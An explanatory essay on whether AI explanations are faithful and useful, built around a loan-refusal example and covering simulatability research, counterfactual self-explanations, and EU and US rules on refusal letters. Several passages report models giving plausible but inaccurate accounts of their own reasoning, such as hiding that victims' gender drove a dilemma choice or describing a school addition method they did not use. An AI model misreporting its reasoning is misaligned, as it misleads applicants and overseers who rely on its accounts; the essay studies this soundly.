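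A lender could run this test too. Suppose its language model approves an application but refuses it once someone adds the line "the branch manager has doubts about this one". If the refusal letter mentions only a missed payment, it omits something that changed the decision. The letter isn't necessarily false, because the missed payment may also have mattered, just as a student's mother may really have used Tide. But an applicant who cleared the missed payment might still be refused.

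The test works only on models that follow the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal problem, because more capable models are harder to mislead and so give researchers fewer cases to examine. They quote the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and risks, in which the company wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Even when the test works, it covers only the kind of influence that the researchers planted, so a model that hides the influence of a professor's tip might still accurately describe how it weighs debt against income.

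### How much an explanation helps prediction

Mayne and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that needs no trick. They reason that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The test is counterfactual simulation, with language models making the predictions.

Suppose a language model rejects a loan application and explains why. A second model, the predictor, is given the application, the rejection and another application with a lower debt ratio. It predicts the first model's decision on the other application, once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of applications and compare how often the predictor is right with and without the explanations. If its accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the explanations have added nine percentage points.

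Nine points can be a modest improvement or a very large one, depending on how many mistakes there were to correct. Without the explanations, the predictor was wrong 30 percent of the time, so 30 points was the most it could have gained. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

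In the example, the score is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors on balance. A rise from 90 to 99 percent is also nine points, but it scores 0.90. A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, and 0 means they made no difference. A fall from 70 to 64 percent scores −0.20, because the explanations misled the predictor more often than they helped. The measure is unstable when the predictor is nearly always right without the explanations, because the divisor is then close to zero.

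The result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose. If the two inputs are too different, the predictor needs information that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the predictor then has to guess whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Inserting random words or inventing cases can produce inputs that make no sense, such as medically impossible patients. For most of their tasks, Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features.

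The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs. The tasks were to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether employees would quit and whether bank customers would respond to marketing, and to resolve moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37, or 4 to 11 percentage points before normalization. The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 0.43, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 0.06.

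A perfect score is impossible if a model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure this effect. A predictor that knew each model's most likely answer to every question could have scored at most 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The models' explanations scored 0.36 and 0.35, so most of the shortfall came from something other than randomness.

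### Whether models know something that outsiders don't

An explanation can be helpful without drawing on self-knowledge. Nisbett and Bellows found that outsiders could reproduce the reasons people gave without having seen the file. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
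|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than an outside model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a model having seen its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, also had an advantage.

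In the table, outsiders' explanations were also about nine-tenths as helpful as the models' own. The models' explanations therefore mostly told the predictors why a sensible system might give that answer, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people provide. The remaining advantage doesn't prove that models observe their own workings. A model that has learned to treat chest pain as the main sign of heart disease may use that belief both to make the diagnosis and to write the explanation. Its explanation would then predict its behavior better than an outsider's, without any introspection.

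### Highly misleading explanations

Explanations can help on average even if some of them do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15 percent for the smallest Qwen model and between about 6 and 9 percent for the larger commercial models.

In one example, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue whoever was in the way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The explanation was plausible but gave no indication that the victims' gender mattered.

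This does not seem to be the usual pattern. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task, rather than covering up social bias. A lender could not rely on that conclusion for any particular refusal, and would need to test its own model by changing the applicant's sex or race.

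### Predictors that ignore the explanation

Researchers can test thousands of explanations by using language models as predictors, but a predictor may already be able to do the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose test cases so that the model being explained had classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore match the model's answer 50 percent of the time.

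On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the categories agreed with the model more than 70 percent of the time. They must therefore have matched at least 40 percent of its errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), probably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. For one set of biographies, an explanation listing "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as signs of a dentist scored no better than one listing "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist.

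An obvious remedy is to hide the category names, so that the predictor has to choose between "Class 1" and "Class 2". Poché and colleagues found that this creates another shortcut. They wrote a fake explanation that only revealed which class was which and contained nothing about how the model worked, and it beat every genuine method they tested.

These findings cast only limited doubt on the results of Mayne and colleagues. Poché and colleagues did not test models' explanations of their own answers, and they say their evidence doesn't prove that predictors fail to use explanations. Mayne and colleagues also subtract the accuracy that predictors reach without the explanation, so a predictor's prior knowledge can't count as a gain. If predictors sometimes ignore good explanations, the measured gain will be too low. A gain near zero is therefore hard to interpret, because the explanation may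 be uninformative or the predictor may not have used it.

It is unclear whether people would benefit as much as the predictors did. A refused loan applicant starts with less information about lending than a language model has, so they could learn more from an explanation, but they may also read it less carefully.

### The argument that faithfulness tests don't suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual faithfulness tests that alter the input and compare the outputs work on self-explanations at all. They argue that language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The same model can give different answers to the same input. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a model may process two inputs differently even when they look alike to us. And a model may still label a review as positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed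 a feeling, because it relies on information from its training instead of the text.

Some researchers doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because they think a language model has no access to the process that produces its answers and writes the explanation the same way it writes everything else. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, much as putting reasons into words can disrupt people's judgments.

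Mayne and colleagues' test avoids some of these problems. They estimated the effect of randomness for two models, used real records instead of damaged texts, and got similar results with differently worded prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Their objections therefore support repeating tests and measuring the noise, but don't show that testing is hopeless. The advantage of self-explanations is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no access to their own processes, unless shared beliefs explain that advantage.

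Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether self-explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. A doctor could read a model's case for and against a diagnosis, check it against the patient's records and reach a conclusion without knowing how the model works. That would not help the refused applicant, who needs to know why the lender's model turned them down. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly accept this limit, since they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

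### Asking a model what would change its answer

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a general account of reasons. If a language model tells the applicant that an income of 65 would have been enough, the lender can enter that income and see whether the decision changes.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and then edited it as little as possible to try to change its own classification. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and counted how often the classification changed. Larger models succeeded far more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size (the correlation between size and success was 0.87).

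That trend must eventually level off, since success rates can't exceed 100 percent. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but saw no clear trend among commercial models. Increasing size may improve explanations only until models reach a moderate level of ability.

The prompt also affected the edits. When the researchers had the model name the key evidence before changing it, the edits were smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's classification less often. This prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A lender could have the same problem if it asked its model to justify its decisions in terms that loan officers would recognize.

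Success on this test is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. A model can succeed just by understanding reviews, because changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review would change almost any competent classifier's answer. Comparing each model's edits with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations, would help to distinguish self-knowledge from this general understanding. The loan example has the same weakness, because almost any lender will approve an applicant whose income is high enough. A model would show more self-knowledge if it could give the exact income at which its own decision changes.

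### Prediction and process

A model's explanation can help people predict its answers and still misdescribe how it reached them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

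The school method predicts the right answer every time, so the explanation would do well on any test that rewards accurate predictions, but it is a false account of what happened inside the model. This is probably because the model learned to add by adjusting its internal workings during training, but learned to explain addition from text that people had written. Similarly, the lender looks up each score in a table but explains it as a subtraction.

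An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output without reflecting the process that produced it. Sun treats faithfulness and utility (how much an explanation helps people achieve their goals) as separate qualities that need separate tests. Normalized Simulatability Gain falls between the two. It measures whether an explanation identifies the factors that would change a model's output, which is one meaning of faithfulness, but it doesn't test whether the explanation correctly describes how the model combined those factors.

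The difference matters most when a model might have a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary tasks in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. They say it is an open question how faithfulness in these tasks relates to faithfulness when a model tries to hide its reasoning. They also warn that average faithfulness may not be enough for safety-critical uses, which need worst-case guarantees. A model could explain thousands of loan decisions faithfully and still give a false reason for the one an auditor most needs to understand.

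Researchers can also try to read a model's reasons from its internal activity instead of asking the model for them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms but was making progress on translating internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors built on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

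A translation of this kind, of a model's internal activity, is itself a post-hoc explanation and could be as fluent and as wrong as the model's own account. To check a translation of how a model added 36 and 59, researchers could compare it with the pathways they had already traced. To check a translation of how a language model decided to refuse a loan, they would first have to trace the pathways, or change the internal activity that the translation describes and see whether the decision also changes.

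## When an explanation cannot be both simple and complete

Even if researchers could trace every pathway through the language model that refused the loan, the record would be far too long for the applicant to read. Any version short enough to read would leave out nearly all of it. For a large model, NIST's requirements that explanations be understandable and faithful therefore conflict.

### The parameter-count objection

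Google raised this problem in its comments on the NIST draft, using as its example GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the numbers a network learns in training and uses to compute its outputs, whereas the loan formula has four numbers. Reading the weights at one per second would take about 5,500 years. Google wrote that nobody could comprehend an account of how they all interact, and that producing one for every output would take too much computation. It concluded that useful explanations often need simplifications, generalizations or analogies, which might violate the Explanation Accuracy principle if it is read literally.

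Google is right about the weights, but an explanation doesn't have to describe them. The lender can find out whether a clean payment record would have changed a language model's decision by running the model again on the altered application. The answer takes one sentence, however many weights the model has. The final NIST report allows for this, since an explanation can now reflect "the reason for generating the output" instead of the system's process.

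Simplicity and completeness conflict again when the applicant wants more than one such sentence. A few are enough to work out the whole loan formula. But for a large model, each sentence might be true of only one application, and the lender could produce an unlimited number of them.

Phillips and colleagues say that the right amount of detail depends on the audience. Some readers may get little use from a detailed, accurate account, but a brief one that they can follow easily may describe the system only in part. Phillips and colleagues therefore want flexible measures of accuracy, and they suggest that a system may meet the principles better if it can produce more than one type of explanation. The lender could give the main reason in its letter, the applicant's own figures on a second page, and the formula on its website. Anyone who doubted the letter could check it against the formula.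 A lender that used a large language model could still write the letter and the second page, but would have no readable formula to publish.

Flexibility about detail also needs a limit. Otherwise, a lender could leave out an embarrassing reason and claim that applicants didn't need that much detail. According to Phillips and colleagues, Gilpin and others accept making explanations less complete so that they are easier to interpret, but not if this obscures a system's key limitations. Weller similarly rules out hiding important details. But a lender couldn't tell from these phrases which limitations are key or which details are important.

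Rudin would avoid the conflict between simplicity and completeness by using a model that people can read, and denies that this usually reduces accuracy. Google wrote that replacing GPT-3 with a much simpler model could significantly reduce accuracy on many tasks, but GPT-3 generates text. For credit decisions, Rudin's argument is stronger, and a lender that chooses an unreadable model without needing one creates the conflict itself.

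A readable formula can explain a model completely and faithfully and still be too long to take in. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who saw the model's eight-input formula were worse at predicting the model's prices than people who saw no formula.

### Simplifications that are false in detail

An explanation can simplify by leaving things out or by stating something slightly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is untrue of every real gas, but the law still predicts pressure well under ordinary conditions. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

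In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher uses this idea to defend post-hoc explanations. Critics object that a method like LIME explains one model by building a second one that works differently, so it offers a rationalization instead of an explanation. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, and scientists still gain understanding from them.

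If Fleisher is right, an explanation can be false in detail and still be good, but that doesn't show that any particular explanation is good. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, and use a different model there, whereas a refused applicant usually doesn't know where a simplified explanation fails.

Suppose a lender subtracts 42 points for a missed payment in the past year and 38 for an older one, but tells everyone that a missed payment lowers the score by 40. The figure is wrong for every applicant who has missed a payment, but the error is harmless for someone with a score of 590 and one older missed payment. They would expect a clean record to raise their score to 630, and the actual result, 628, would still be a pass. The error is serious for someone with the same record and a score of 561, who would expect to reach 601 and get the loan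 but would reach 599 and be refused again.

### When an omission misleads

The cases of the two applicants suggest a test that makes Gilpin's "key limitations" and Weller's "important details" more specific. An omission or simplification misleads if it leads the intended readers to a false conclusion that matters for what they are trying to do, and the missing detail would have prevented this.

To apply the test, the lender has to decide what the explanation is for, find out what readers conclude from it, and check those conclusions against the system. Suppose the lender writes to the original applicant, "One missed payment lowered your score by 40 points, and you were 40 points short." This leaves out income and debt, but an applicant who is deciding whether to dispute the missed payment will correctly conclude that a successful dispute would get them the loan.

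Suppose the lender also rejects anyone who has applied within the past six months. The applicant gets the bank to correct its record, applies again a month later and is refused again. Everything in the letter was true, but it misled the applicant by omitting the waiting period.

A short warning can prevent some mistakes. If the letter lists "two of the five reasons", the applicant won't think they are the only ones. But a warning wouldn't have helped the applicant with 561 points, who needed the exact figure.

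The test has two weaknesses. It depends on the explanation's purpose, which the lender usually chooses. The letter about the missed payment would leave out far too much for a regulator looking for discrimination. The test also depends on what readers conclude, which the lender can learn only by asking some of them. A developer may not notice that an explanation is misleading, because they know the system too well to be misled by it.

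### Clear but false explanations

An explanation can be understandable, faithful, both, or neither. For the applicant with 560 points, the four combinations might look like this.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | "One missed payment cost you 40 points, and you were 40 points short." | "Your debt ratio was above our limit of 25 percent." (The lender has no such limit.) |
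| Not understandable | The formula in statistical notation, with no definitions | A chart of unlabelled scores from an older version of the formula |

Of these, the clear but false explanation may do the most harm. An applicant who can't follow the statistical notation knows this and can ask for help, but one who believes in the 25 percent limit has no reason to ask. They might reduce their debt ratio from 30 to 25 percent, which would raise their score only to 575, and never think to dispute the missed payment.

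Baer and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support this concern. In one, by Morrison and others, incorrect explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds with the help of an AI system, especially if they weren't experts. In the other, by Spitzer and others, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles while they worked with the AI. They also did worse afterwards, when they worked alone, apparently because the explanations had taught them something false about architecture.

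The ranking can change with circumstances. A true explanation that nobody understands can also do serious harm if it discourages people from challenging a wrong decision. A clear but false explanation is sometimes easier to expose. For example, an applicant who gets below the limit the lender gave them and is refused again has evidence that the lender misinformed them.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

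Baer and colleagues tested how wrong a simplified explanation can be before it stops helping. Their participants were 200 people in the UK and the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw jagged lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line had 200 points, and the researchers had added a 30-point peak (for Class A) or valley (for Class B) somewhere along it. The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the added part was hard to find by eye.

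The explanation was a heatmap over the line, like those from feature attribution methods, highlighting the part that had supposedly decided the class. No AI system was involved. The researchers set the classes themselves, so they knew the true explanation and could control how far the heatmap departed from it. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the added peak or valley.

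Each person predicted the class of 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, a form of forward simulation. Even a correctly placed highlight didn't reveal the answer, because it showed people where to look but not whether a peak or a valley meant Class A.

| Correctness of the highlight | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
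|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get half of the answers right, so the two groups with the least accurate highlights had learned very little. People's accuracy was significantly lower at 70 percent correctness than at either 85 or 100 percent. It was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85 percent than at 100, but that comparison was inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Small errors in an explanation may therefore reduce people's accuracy considerably or not at all.

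There was no significant drop between 70 and 55 percent correctness, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent. Lower correctness seemed to reduce the number of people who succeeded at all, and nobody in the bottom two groups got more than 75 percent right.

I would be wrong to call a threshold the only possibility, however.

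The average fell by similar amounts from 100 to 85 percent (6.6 points) and from 85 to 70 percent (8.1 points). By then it was so close to the level of guessing that it could fall only a little further. A steady decline would produce similar figures.

Fully correct explanations were not enough for everyone either. In the group with correctly placed highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 could describe the pattern that separated the classes. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 described it correctly, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 found none. The other 11 may have learned to use the highlights without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. Some people in every group wrote only about the highlights and not about the line underneath.

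Many participants also did not notice that they had learned little. In the group with fully correct highlights, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group whose highlights were 70 percent correct, 40 percent still agreed, as did 37 percent in the group at 55 percent, although both groups' predictions were barely better than guesses.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the misplaced highlights misled people or were merely useless. It also tested only one kind of error, and real attribution methods make others. Still, it gives reason not to assume that an explanation that is 70 percent correct is 70 percent as useful. The 40-point figure for missed payments was never off by more than 2 points, yet one applicant still got the wrong answer from it.

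### A good credit rating and a refused phone contract

Credit refusals are hard to explain both simply and completely, because lay people need the reasons and the company often wants to keep its method secret.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information suggested that she had very good credit.

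The agency argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. In 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had not told CK enough to understand the score, or had at least failed to justify withholding more. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had complied, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation means by "meaningful information about the logic involved".

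The Vienna court had already consulted an expert, who thought CK should get at least the data about her that was used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the information.

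The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The judges based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. CK could not effectively contest a decision if the reasons she received were not the ones behind it.

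The judges relied on the same purpose to reject two kinds of complete explanation. A company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They also ruled that a complicated process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. This partly answers Google's objection. A company whose model has 175 billion weights must still give the customer a true and readable explanation, though it doesn't have to list the weights.

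The judges wrote that the Vienna court could, for example, accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender in the worked example could tell the applicant that a clean payment record would have been enough. But the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, and this explanation mentions only one of the three inputs. The lender would be safer if it also named income and debt.

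The Court of Justice assumed, without deciding, that the actual assessment differed from what the agency had told CK, and held that, if it did, the agency must explain the difference. If the Vienna court is right, "equal weighting" was a clear but false explanation, like telling the refused applicant that income, debt and missed payments all count equally.

The judgment is less helpful on how CK could check whether a new explanation was true. The expert's list would have let her do so, but a short explanation in plain language usually won't. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets therefore can't stand. An authority that sees the formula could also compare it with what the company told the customer, though the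 judgment requires the disclosure for a different reason. It would be sensible to give the customer a readable explanation and to give a complete one to somebody able to check it.

### Refusal letters in the United States

Regulation B, the US rule on refusal letters, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A letter must give specific reasons, so telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, uses the standard "actually considered or scored", which is close to the European phrase "actually applied".

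The two systems differ more over what an applicant must be told about each factor. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender in the worked example could therefore write "payment history" without mentioning the missed payment or the 40 points.

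A reason that names only a factor can be faithful and still mislead by omission. Suppose a lender's model subtracts points from people who have few credit accounts, and the lender gives the reason as "number of credit accounts". An applicant might assume they have too many, close two of them and lower their score further. The lender named the right factor but was allowed to leave out that the applicant had too few accounts, which the applicant needed to know.

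The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. The lender still has to name every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". An applicant might find that reason baffling, but replacing it with a more sensible-sounding one would make the explanation false.

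The reasons a lender gives must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the letter must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used some of the same factors. A lender that automatically refuses people because of a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

Many lenders rely on credit scores from other companies, so they can easily end up explaining the score instead of their own decision. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered such a score. The CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, because they may not explain why the lender refused the loan.

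The agency repeated this point in a 2023 circular, later printed in the Federal Register (2024). An earlier circular on refusals based on algorithms, from 2022, had stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their models are too complex for them to understand easily. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with other guidance, for a total of nearly 70 documents (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). But the circulars had interpreted the regulation, which itself requires specific and accurate reasons, and the commentary contains no exception for complex models.

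The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026. Its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to refusal letters for either set of amendments. The May 1 rule removed "denial-reason data", but this is information lenders report about small-business loans, not what they tell applicants.

The earlier rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date of July 21 and could make refusal letters less useful. It states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Previously, an applicant who learned that length of residence had counted against them might have argued that this factor disadvantaged people of their national origin. Under the rule, the letter would be just as accurate, but the applicant could no longer use it to make that argument under Regulation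 B. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* reports that a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second European right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organization used the output of certain high-risk systems to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness.

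The article covers only the "main elements", so it explicitly allows an incomplete explanation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is likely to matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. For example, if a loan officer consulted the score and refused the loan, the applicant could ask how much the score had contributed. The formula would not show this, and the officer might not be able to say reliably either.

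Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would also postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that applicants cannot use their right under Article 86 until those rules apply.

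## Signalling that a system is outside its designed conditions

A lender can follow all of these rules and still be explaining a decision that its formula was unfit to make. Suppose the developers built the loan score for people with incomes of 15 to 150 (in thousands of dollars), and someone applies with an income of 400, a debt ratio of 150 and no missed payments. The score is 600 + 800 − 450 = 950, so the lender approves the loan. Yet this applicant owes $600,000 a year in debt payments, which is 1.5 times their income. "Your income added 800 points" would be a true and readable explanation, but nobody could learn from it that the applicant's income is outside the range the developers built the formula for.

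### Flagging, abstaining and describing limits in advance

Phillips and colleagues word their remedy differently across their report. In the introduction, they write that a system "should indicate when it is operating outside its designed conditions", which would let the lender approve the loan and attach a warning. Under their Knowledge Limits principle, the system "only operates" in those conditions and when it is confident enough, so the formula shouldn't score the application at all. In the conclusion, they write more loosely that the system "expresses its knowledge limits", which a notice on the lender's website might satisfy.

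| Response | What the lender does with an income of 400 | Closest NIST wording |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Gives the score with a warning that the income is out of range | "should indicate" |
| Abstaining | Gives no score and passes the application to a loan officer | "only operates" |
| Describing limits in advance | States publicly that the score is for incomes of 15 to 150 | "expresses its knowledge limits" |

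Describing a system's designed conditions in advance works only if someone compares them with the case being decided. How well a flag works depends on how people respond to warnings. Abstention is the safest of the three for the decision itself, but someone else then has to decide, and an applicant who hears nothing may not know why the answer is taking so long. In their fuller discussion, Phillips and colleagues combine abstaining with flagging. They want systems to identify and declare their limits so that the systems don't give a judgment where it would be inappropriate.

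They also warn that describing a system's limits can reveal how it works. An applicant who knows that the lender checks incomes above 150 by hand could report 149.

### Whether this is a property of explanations

One might object that the fourth principle concerns the system and not its explanations, since a lender could meet it by silently passing every unusual application to an officer.

The objection is right about abstaining but not about flagging. Phillips and colleagues point out that their other principles implicitly assume a system is working within its limits. When it isn't, a clear and faithful explanation can make the output look better founded than it is. A loan officer who reads that income added 800 points will probably conclude that the score measures this applicant's risk as well as anyone else's. The explanation fails the previous section's test for misleading omissions,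 because that conclusion is false, it matters to the officer's decision, and a short warning would have prevented it.

The notice a system gives when it abstains can also be a good or bad explanation. If a bird classifier reports that a photograph is too blurred to identify the species, the user knows to take a sharper one. But if the real problem is that the training data contained no birds of that species, the notice is unfaithful and the user will waste time taking more photographs.

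### The apple and the blurred bird

NIST gives the example of a system that classifies birds by species. A photograph of an apple is out of scope, so none of the species is the right answer, however sharp the photograph is. A blurred photograph of a bird is in scope and has a right answer, but the system can't identify it with confidence.

Low confidence often doesn't reveal both problems. Many classifiers divide 100 percent of their confidence among a fixed set of labels. If all the labels are bird species, the classifier cannot output "not a bird", and it might label a red apple a cardinal with 97 percent confidence. The loan formula has the same weakness. An applicant with a score of 601 is in scope but close to the pass mark of 600, so a small error in the data could reverse the decision. The applicant with 950 points is out of scope, but the approval looks certain because the score is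 so far above the pass mark.

"Designed conditions" is also ambiguous. It can mean the conditions that the developers specified or a regulator approved, or the range of data from which the system learned. A bird of an unfamiliar species is within the classifier's purpose but outside its training data. The loan formula, however, might work well for an income of 155 even though the lender has no approval to use it there. NIST's principle covers both meanings, because it applies when a system is not "designed or approved to operate" and when its answers are unreliable.

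### When to answer and when to abstain

For cases in scope, the standard rule dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites as an optimal rule for rejecting cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, which means

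answer only if p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong loan decision costs the lender $5,000 on average and an officer's review costs $500, then c is 0.1, and the system should decide only cases where it has at least a 90 percent chance of being right. If reviews cost $2,000, c is 0.4 and a 60 percent chance is enough.

The simple version treats all mistakes as equally expensive, although a lender usually loses more by lending to someone who defaults than by refusing someone who would have repaid. The right threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The lender pays for the review, but a wrongly refused applicant bears much of the harm from a mistake and would probably want the lender to use a stricter threshold.

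The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. A system is well calibrated if it is right in about 90 percent of the cases to which it assigns 90 percent confidence, and likewise at other levels. If it is right in only 70 percent of those cases, the lender will let it decide many that should have gone to an officer.

People are imperfectly calibrated too. In the research that Phillips and colleagues review, most people, including experts, estimated their own general ability poorly. They were better at rating their confidence in a particular decision, and often noticed their own errors without being told. For example, eyewitnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy if questioning and time haven't contaminated their memories. This suggests asking about confidence in each decision instead of asking a person, or perhaps a language model, how good they are at a task.

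### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule does not flag the applicant with 950 points if the system wrongly treats a high score as near-certainty. A range check would flag this applicant because the income of 400 is outside the range for which the developers built the formula. The lender's software checks each input this way before calculating anything.

Checking the output instead would be less reliable. Someone with an income of 150 can score at most 900, so a score of 950 is suspicious. But an applicant with an income of 400 and a debt ratio of 200 would score 800, which looks ordinary.

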